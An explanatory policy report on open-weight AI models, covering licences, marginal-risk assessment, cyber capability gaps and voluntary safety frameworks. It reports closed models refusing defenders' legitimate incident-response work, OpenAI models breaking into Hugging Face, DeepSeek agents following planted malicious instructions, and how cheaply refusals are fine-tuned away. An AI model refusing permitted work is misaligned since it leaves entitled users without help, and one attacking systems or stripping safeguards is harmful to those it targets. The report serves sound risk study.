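# How Frontier AI Safety Rules Apply to Open-Weight and Open-Source Models

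## Open-weight releases and who is responsible for them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, change and run. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders can only send it requests through a chat window or a programming interface. Most safety rules for frontier models, the most capable of their time, assume a closed model, where one company can see how people use the model and can correct it or switch it off. An open-weight release divides those powers among many parties and eliminates some of them.

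### What a release contains

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them using other numbers called weights, and predicts the next fragment of text, called a token. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them, over trillions of tokens, until the predictions are good. Programmers do not write the weights, and people cannot read them as they would read a program. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes the weights as compressed knowledge: billions of numbers that shape everything from a model's writing style to its ability to recognise images.

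Lawmakers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough stand-in for how powerful the model is. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six, because each weight takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the weight. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 25 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2×10^11) × (2.5×10^13), or 3×10^25 operations. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually takes a tiny fraction of that.

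Ergo, a model that Amazon (2026) released on 1 December, is a typical open-weight release. Its page on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for model files, offers the weights, a description called a model card, Amazon's own licence, and a few lines of code that load the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, points out that developers usually don't share the training data or training code in releases like this.

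This is the main difference from open-source software, whose source code other programmers can read, correct line by line and rebuild into a working program. Someone who has only the weights cannot repeat the training or trace a fault back to the data that caused it. A participant in the debate over *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* compared weights to a compiled binary, the machine-readable file that a software company ships while keeping the source code private. The comparison holds for inspection but is weaker for modification, because altering a binary is laborious, whereas fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal without any of the original data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore treats access to the weights as the feature that matters most for governance, whatever else the developer withholds.

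### The dispute over the word "open"

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition sets a stricter test for "open source" than many companies do, since they apply the term to any downloadable model. Under the definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

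The definition does not require developers to release the data itself. All Things Open, an open-source publication, explains that European copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them, and that a duty to publish would rule out any open-source model built on medical records. Critics think this concedes too much. In the drafting debate, the participant who made the binary comparison argued that nobody would call a program open source if its makers kept two components secret and merely documented them well. The security writer Bruce Schneier also objects to the definition in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024). One reader replied beneath the post that a terabyte of data is not source code, legally or practically, because privacy and medical law govern much of it.

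Most developers do not accept even the compromise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data information that the definition requires. Fully open models come mostly from research groups. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names the Ai2 institute's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, both of which come with weights, data and code.

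Licences are a separate matter from materials. A permissive licence lets people use, modify, sell and pass on a work if they keep the original notice. DeepSeek's models carry one such licence, MIT, and Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss carry another, Apache 2.0. Other developers write their own conditions, and Lambert collects several:

- Companies that sell access to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue.
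- Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under MIT, but for GLM-5.3 it requires a security review of companies above $10 billion.
- Meta's Llama and Muse licences include a policy on acceptable use and a duty to display the model's name.

Nobel and colleagues add that the Llama 3.1 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate their own terms. Llama therefore fails the Open Source Initiative's test for open-source AI on both its licence and its missing data, while a model like DeepSeek's fails only because of missing materials. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier Mozilla count have a licence approved by the Initiative, but this alone does not make them open-source AI.

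Nobel and colleagues would stop classifying AI systems as either "open" or "closed". They divide a system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Anthropic, for example, publishes Claude's system prompts but not its weights, while Meta published Llama's weights but not its training data. Nobel and colleagues criticise governments for treating openness as a question about weights alone, citing a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA and the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan.

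The complaint about the "open-source" label is fair for transparency or competition policy, but it matters less for misuse, because a stranger who has the weights can run the model and change it. The label still has legal consequences. The EU AI Act exempts some developers from documentation duties if their licence is free and open-source, which gives companies a reason to call their models open-source. Critics call exaggerated claims of openness "openwashing".

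### From the developer to the business user

The original developer pays for the training, decides what to test and picks the licence. After release, the model weights pass to people the developer may never have heard of.

A downstream modifier changes the weights, often by fine-tuning, and publishes the result as a new model. This is common. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that more than 170,000 models on Hugging Face derive from Qwen alone. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's figure of roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of 2026.

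Code contributors work on the software around the model, such as Transformers and vLLM, which are free libraries that load and run weights. A volunteer who fixes a bug in one of these libraries has usually had no part in training the models it runs, and cannot know which models people will run with it.

A hosting site stores and distributes the model files. Hugging Face, for example, hosts more than 3 million public models. It can delete a file from its own servers, but it does not see what people do with the file after they download it.

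A cloud company runs the model on its own machines and sells access. Amazon is both the developer of Ergo and a cloud company that offers it. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can use Ergo through Amazon's Bedrock service or download the weights from Hugging Face. On Bedrock, Amazon stands between the customer and the model much as the developer of a closed model would, but it no longer does once the customer has downloaded the weights.

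The last party is the business user, which builds the model into a product or an internal tool. The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that a company that runs the weights itself takes over access control, usage monitoring, content safeguards and the handling of security flaws. The company may also lack an indemnity (a supplier's promise to cover legal claims), which many hosted services include.

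### Which safety measures survive release

Developers of closed models take some precautions before release, such as testing for dangerous abilities and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests for, say, help with a weapon. Other precautions depend on the developer keeping control of the model after release.

| Measure | Closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
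| Testing before release | The developer can test again later and restrict the model if new dangers appear | Still works, but a danger that the tests miss is out for good, and testers must also consider what others could turn the model into |
| Refusal training | Works until users find a way round it, which the developer can then close | Comes with the weights, but a modifier can remove it |
| Usage monitoring | The developer can see requests | Only whoever runs the model can see requests |
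| Account bans | The developer can shut a user out | A cloud company can shut a user out of its service; the user can download the weights instead |
| Patches | The developer can replace the model for everyone | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The hosting site can delete its copy; all others remain |

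Refusal training is the hard case because, as Özcan and colleagues note, users can fine-tune a model out of its safeguards with minimal cost and effort. They also point to research in which users accidentally weakened safeguards through small, seemingly harmless changes that standard evaluations often failed to detect. Someone who modifies a model may therefore publish a less safe version without knowing it.

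Licence terms are the nearest substitute for account bans, but a weak one. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. Özcan and colleagues cite this case as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely, but Google has little way to exercise that right over a copy on a computer it cannot reach. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested many of these conditions.

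How much control remains after an open-weight release depends partly on the model's size. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that downloaded models have no "kill switch", and that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. People who lack that hardware have to rent it or go through a cloud company. A company that runs the model for them can monitor and ban them, but no company has that control over someone who runs a model on their own laptop.

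A developer can comply with a rule about testing or documentation before release whether its weights are open or closed. But Nobel and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight frontier models cannot comply with a rule that requires them to monitor, patch or shut down every copy, and that such a rule would in practice prohibit the release of these models.

### Who publishes open weights in late 2026

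Most of the capable open-weight models come from China. Hedlin's list from September consists of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. By March 2026 people had downloaded Chinese open models 1.15 billion times in total, against 723 million for American ones, by the count of *The ATOM Report* (2026). The current leader is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November. It matched a closed model that had come out 64 days earlier, by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

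Amazon's Ergo ranks first among American models on the same measure. In late October, the French company Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Meta had turned towards closed models after Llama but returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, released under Apache 2.0 according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. By October it had added Muse Spark Open under its own terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed (Fortune, 2026), although OpenAI and Google publish the weights of other models.

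### Three example developers

The laws differ in whom they cover, and three invented developers make it possible to compare them on the same facts.

- Developer A is a company with $2 billion in annual revenue. It releases the weights of a model that it trained with 2×10^26 operations.
- Developer B is a startup with $20 million in annual revenue. It trained its model with 3×10^25 operations and releases the weights under a permissive licence.
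- Developer C is a volunteer who downloads A's model, fine-tunes it with 10^21 operations and uploads the result.

A's model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold US state laws use to define a frontier model. B's was trained with fewer than that but more than 10^25, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and places it in the Act's top class.

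C used 1/200,000 as much computation as A. If A's model has a trillion weights, C's 10^21 operations are enough to train it on about 170 million more tokens, compared with the roughly 33 trillion A used. Yet the file C uploads contains nearly everything A's training produced, possibly without the refusals. Whether C's model counts as the product of 10^21 operations, or of A's 2×10^26 plus C's, depends on each law's rules for counting computation.

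## How much risk an open-weight release adds

The danger of releasing a model's weights depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Someone planning a crime can already use search engines, older open-weight models, and closed models, whose refusals users can sometimes get around. The US government adopted marginal risk as a test for open weights in 2024, and OpenAI used it in 2025 when deciding to release gpt-oss.

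### The marginal risk method

The idea entered the policy debate through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and more than twenty co-authors. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers had shown that such models could help with dangerous tasks, but had often not checked whether people could do those tasks without them. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for checking this. One of their cases, the automated search for software flaws, is the example used here.

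1. Identify the threat: who would attack whom, and how. "Cyberattacks" is too broad. A criminal gang that uses a model to find unknown flaws in a company's software is specific enough.
2. Establish the existing risk, without the open model. Attackers have long had tools that feed a program random input until it crashes, and skilled people find flaws by hand.
3. Establish the existing defences. Software companies pay outsiders to report flaws, run the same search tools on their own code, and send out patches.
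4. Look for evidence of added risk. The comparison is between what the gang achieves with the open model and what it achieves without it, given the defences already in place.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. The company can run the model too, and may find the flaw first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that customers install patches promptly.

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, because downloadable image models had made these much easier to produce and nobody had a good defence. They also reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps needed to assess added risk, which left that risk unknown for most threats.

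The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, adopted the same test in a July 2024 report. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set risk thresholds, and keep the ability to act if a model crossed them.

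Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then the strongest open-weight model, a week before NTIA published its report. By Raschka's count, it was 71 days behind the best closed model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Open-weight models are about as close to the frontier by that measure as they were then, but frontier models have become much more capable, especially at cyberattacks. NTIA's finding that the evidence was thin was therefore based on much weaker models than the ones people can download now.

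### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The abilities of a new open-weight model have usually been available for some months in a closed model, whose developer monitors its use. The open-weight release makes them available without that monitoring. Defenders have the months between the two releases to prepare.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first estimate of this gap for cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged from ones that someone with a technical background could do to ones that would normally take a specialist with ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai),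 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. In "The Last Ones", the network it reports on in detail, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines on its own. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI uses the short tasks and this network together to estimate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

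AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Nobody defends the simulated network, so a model that succeeds there might not succeed against a well-run company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly understate their abilities. The open-weight models were also cheaper, with a full-length attempt on the network costing $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' list prices, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though a weaker model may fail at the same step every time.

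AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a wider gap when it looked beyond cyber. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from exam statistics. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

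σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point lead makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times as high, so it would solve around 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

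By DeepSeek's own figures, the same model is only two months behind. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public problems may have been in a model's training data, so unpublished tests are better evidence. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

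Other researchers have measured the gap with different tests and models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general and cyber abilities. The research group Epoch AI tracks a general index built from many benchmarks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the cyber version of that index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports results on three new simulated networks with stronger security.

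| Measurement | Open-weight model | Abilities | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
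| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months |

All of these count from the day a closed model became public. Raschka points out that developers may have had the same abilities in private for some time before that.

The lag has stayed within a few months, while the abilities available for download have grown quickly. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of "The Last Ones" on average. A month later, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 just before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. Kimi K3 was also much weaker at turning known browser flaws into attacks. It ran code of its choice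 on the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so in about 20.

By November that margin had closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on the new networks as Claude Mythos 5, which AISI treats as representing the closed frontier of June 2026, although neither model completed the hardest network. Within months of AISI's July report, open-weight models had repeated the large jumps that closed models made that spring. The report had warned that its estimate could not predict whether this would happen.

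### How long safeguards last

The gap would matter less if the safeguards on open-weight models worked reliably. CAISI's first test of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, suggested that their safeguards were weak even before anyone tampered with the weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get round refusals), compared with 8% for American models. Software agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them.

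The difference here is more between developers than between open and closed models. One of the four American models in the evaluation, gpt-oss, is open-weight, and later Chinese models have done better. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, and that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

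GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks in tests by the safety group SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model probably refused more cyber requests in CAISI's test because those requests had a plainly malicious aim. It seems to detect bad intentions when the user states them, but not when the user only gives it the task.

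CAISI says such tests give only a minimum estimate of the danger of open weights, because they leave the model as its developer released it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites AISI findings that fine-tuning away a model's refusals takes minutes and very little training data. One person can publish a copy without refusals for everyone else to use, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that thousands of these copies are already on Hugging Face. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI had delayed for extra safety testing.

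Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Some train a model to resist later tampering, and others try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a method called unlearning. Critics cited by Özcan and colleagues object that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined user. A likely reason for such failures is that training a model to suppress knowledge leaves much of it in the weights, where further training can bring it back.

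*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data before training models with 6.9 billion weights. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation, and the models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training.

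The protection from filtering depends on the attacker's budget. By the usual estimate, fine-tuning 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes 6 × (6.9×10^9) × (3×10^8), or about 1.2×10^19 operations. Developer C, the volunteer in the earlier example, used about 80 times as many. The attacker would still have to collect the text that was filtered out, which may be harder. The study also found that a filtered model can use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt or through a search tool, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for.

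Filtering probably suits biology better than cyber. The knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous is a small and fairly separate part of what a general model learns. But finding flaws in programs takes skills similar to those for writing or repairing programs, so a developer that filtered them out would probably damage the coding ability that most customers want. Open-weight models have also advanced fastest in cyber.

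### Misuse so far

The best documented harm from open models, and the one Kapoor and colleagues singled out, is the production of sexual images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were making these images with downloadable image models on their own computers, where no company could see or stop them. There is less evidence of harm from open language models. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking that as evidence of safety.

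Since then, open-weight models have become good enough at hacking to test the warnings. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it and others said the consequences could be severe if such abilities reached the wrong people. By early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached that level. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public sign of harm and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked.

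A wave of critical software flaws followed in late October, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but is "nervous about it" and concedes that "fine" may be too mild a word for an expensive period of repair for the software industry. Lambert does not show that open-weight models caused the wave. People using closed models can find the same flaws, and many who find them are trying to fix them.

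An experiment at Epoch AI gives more direct evidence of what an attacker could do. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix can appear in the public source code before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to identify flaws from such fixes and produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Lambert replies that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, and that finding the flaw is only one of several steps. That is true, but finding the flaw often takes the most expertise, and GLM-5.3 did it at a price many criminals could pay.

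The record is also likely to understate misuse of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic can see requests to their own models and publish reports about the accounts they ban. Nobody can monitor open-weight models on private machines this way, and an investigator may never learn which model an attacker used. A count of known incidents will therefore show more misuse of closed models even if the true numbers are equal.

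### When small additions accumulate

Step 4 of the method compares each release with what already exists, including every earlier release. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard is "a moving target", because each release raises the baseline for the next. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable tests.

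As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten developers each release a model in turn, and each release raises the risk of some harm by 2% over its level just before. A regulator that blocks only releases adding 5% or more would block none of them, but together they would raise the risk by about 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22).

The regulator could fix this by measuring every release against a fixed baseline, the risk before the first release. The second release would then bring the total increase to 4% and the third to 6.1%, so the regulator would block the third. But the third developer can fairly complain that its model adds no more risk than either of the first two, which remain available. Blocking it prevents only a 2% rise, and prevents nothing if a competitor in another country then publishes an equivalent model.

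Measuring risk against a moving baseline shows whether blocking this one release would make people safer. A fixed baseline shows what the policy of allowing such releases has done so far, and whether to change that policy or strengthen defences. A government needs both figures, but a single company deciding on a single model has little reason to work out the fixed-baseline figure.

The 22% figure also depends on nothing else changing between releases. If defenders cut the risk by 2% after each release, the risk after ten is (1.02 × 0.98)^10, or about 0.996 times its starting level. So step 5, the ease of defence, matters more for a series of releases than for any one of them. Defence also depends on how quickly defenders act. A company that takes a year to replace old software gains little from a gap of four to seven months.

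The result also depends on how the assessor treats closed models. If the assessor assumes that criminals can use a closed model freely, an open-weight model of equal ability seems to add no risk. In practice, the closed model's developer may notice criminals and cut them off, and the assessor is supposed to estimate how much difference that makes. CAISI and AISI switch off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That makes sense for measuring the capability gap, but the result does not show how much help a criminal could get from the public version.

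### Defenders, outside scrutiny and the costs of restriction

The evidence so far concerns attackers, but step 5 also covers what defenders gain from a release. The clearest example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the defenders, who had to analyse large numbers of real attack commands, first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The models' guardrails could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what usually takes days.

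Closed models carried out the attack in this case and an open-weight model helped stop it, but this is only one case. Closed developers could meet part of defenders' need by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer refusals, but a team under attack has no time to apply for access. Defenders also have a harder job than attackers in one respect, because they have to repair every flaw and get users to install the repairs, as the Firefox experiment shows, while an attacker needs only one flaw left open.

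Open weights also let outsiders check a model without asking its developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, which let an American agency closely examine a Chinese company's model. AISI says some of its safety research needs access to weights. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) adds that auditors can look for hidden faults before a hospital or a bank relies on a model, and that users can keep their data on their own machines. Developers could preserve many of these benefits by giving weights only to approved researchers, but ordinary businesses could then no longer run the models privately.

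Gomes argues that restricting open weights can itself reduce safety. Most countries cannot train a frontier model. If they lose access to open weights, Gomes expects people there to depend on foreign cloud companies, turn to suppliers outside Western rules, or use unapproved tools that nobody monitors. As evidence, Gomes cites at least $160 million worth of advanced chips smuggled around US export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they don't concern model weights or show that the restrictions failed to reduce use overall.

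Gomes also notes that researchers have removed safeguards from closed models through the fine-tuning services that companies sell, so keeping weights private does not fully prevent this. But the company can inspect the training data, withdraw the altered model and block the method used.

Hedlin makes a more political version of the argument. If the United States gave up open-weight models, people elsewhere would use Chinese ones, and American researchers would lose the chance to spread better safeguards through their own releases. Some American policymakers would restrict the Chinese models as well, but a US ban would not delete copies in other countries. Hedlin's argument is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against rules that several countries adopt together. Hedlin thinks the US and China could agree on such rules more easily if both had frontier open-weight models.

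The two sides also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Both cite the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from some 30 countries. Özcan and colleagues conclude from it that future open-weight models will probably help moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks or biological experiments. AI Frontiers concludes from the 2025 edition that the effect on the balance between attackers and defenders remains unclear. Both readings can be correct, because a model that helps attackers a great deal can help defenders even more.

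AI Frontiers would allow release unless there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. If necessary, it would accept a requirement for outside evaluation and a documented decision before release. Özcan and colleagues would have developers of the most capable models show that their models are safe before release, because nobody can recall the weights if that judgement turns out to be wrong.

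## Voluntary safety frameworks and open-weight releases

Several developers already document their release decisions under safety frameworks, which are rules they wrote for themselves. A framework lists the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what the developer will do if a model has them. Most of the usual safeguards work only while the weights are private, so a developer that wants to publish them has to apply its framework differently.

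### From threshold to release decision

METR, a research group that tests frontier models, lists several common parts of these frameworks, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on the deployed model, and conditions for halting deployment (METR, 2025).

Suppose Developer A, the large company from the earlier example, sets a biology threshold that a model crosses if it would help a novice make a known biological weapon. If A's new model tests below the threshold, A can release it. If the model crosses the threshold, A must add safeguards and show that they bring the risk back down. For a closed model, A can screen requests and ban suspicious accounts. OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a closed system that it treated as above its biology threshold.

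A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer secure them, and it can't screen requests or ban users on copies that other people run. It therefore has to keep the model below the capability threshold even after someone hostile has fine-tuned it. A threshold that would only require extra safeguards for a closed model comes close to banning the release of an open-weight one.

A's test also has to anticipate ways of drawing out dangerous abilities that people discover only after release, because A cannot then tighten access.

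If a model crosses a threshold but would be useful to science, Özcan and colleagues suggest giving its weights only to approved researchers, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. The developer would keep some control over who has the model, but ordinary businesses and volunteers would not get it.

### The Seoul commitments

Many companies wrote their frameworks to fulfill a promise they made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. That promise, published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had sixteen original signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and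 Zhipu from China. The UK government had added more signatories by February 2025, including Nvidia.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In it, the company would:

- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them;
- assess its models against those thresholds, including before deployment;
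- explain how it would keep risks below them;
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not.

The text does not exclude open releases. The signatories promised strong security for "unreleased model weights", which leaves room for releasing them. They also promised to consider "foreseeable use and misuse". Anyone who publishes weights can foresee that somebody will remove the model's refusals, so an assessment that covers only the original model does not meet that promise.

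The definition of frontier AI leaves a larger gap. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, it would exclude an open-weight model that trails the best closed ones by several months, as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did. It would also exclude any closed model that ranked second, which the signatories can hardly have intended. The text gives no computing threshold or other number that would settle which models are covered.

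The commitments are voluntary and set no penalty for breaking them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so two companies can both honor them and still reach opposite decisions about similar models.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 is the most detailed public example of a framework applied to open weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

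The larger gpt-oss model, as OpenAI built it, fell below High in all three areas. But as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges, attackers could fine-tune it after release, and OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI therefore also asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or cyber, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

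To answer them, OpenAI researchers played the attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier open releases for mainly measuring how often a model refused unsafe prompts, since a determined attacker would remove the refusals. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. That budget is generous, given that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

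The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

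The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the High capability level. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals and also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. It had a clear lead on a new test built from unpublished laboratory procedures, but did worse than human experts at finding faults in procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

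The extra training made little difference in cyber. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. It also managed its time badly and abandoned promising approaches too early, and more hacking practice did not fix these general weaknesses. On professional-level challenges it finished three points behind o3, and it could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a downloaded program for flaws, but would probably attract attention doing so on a live network.

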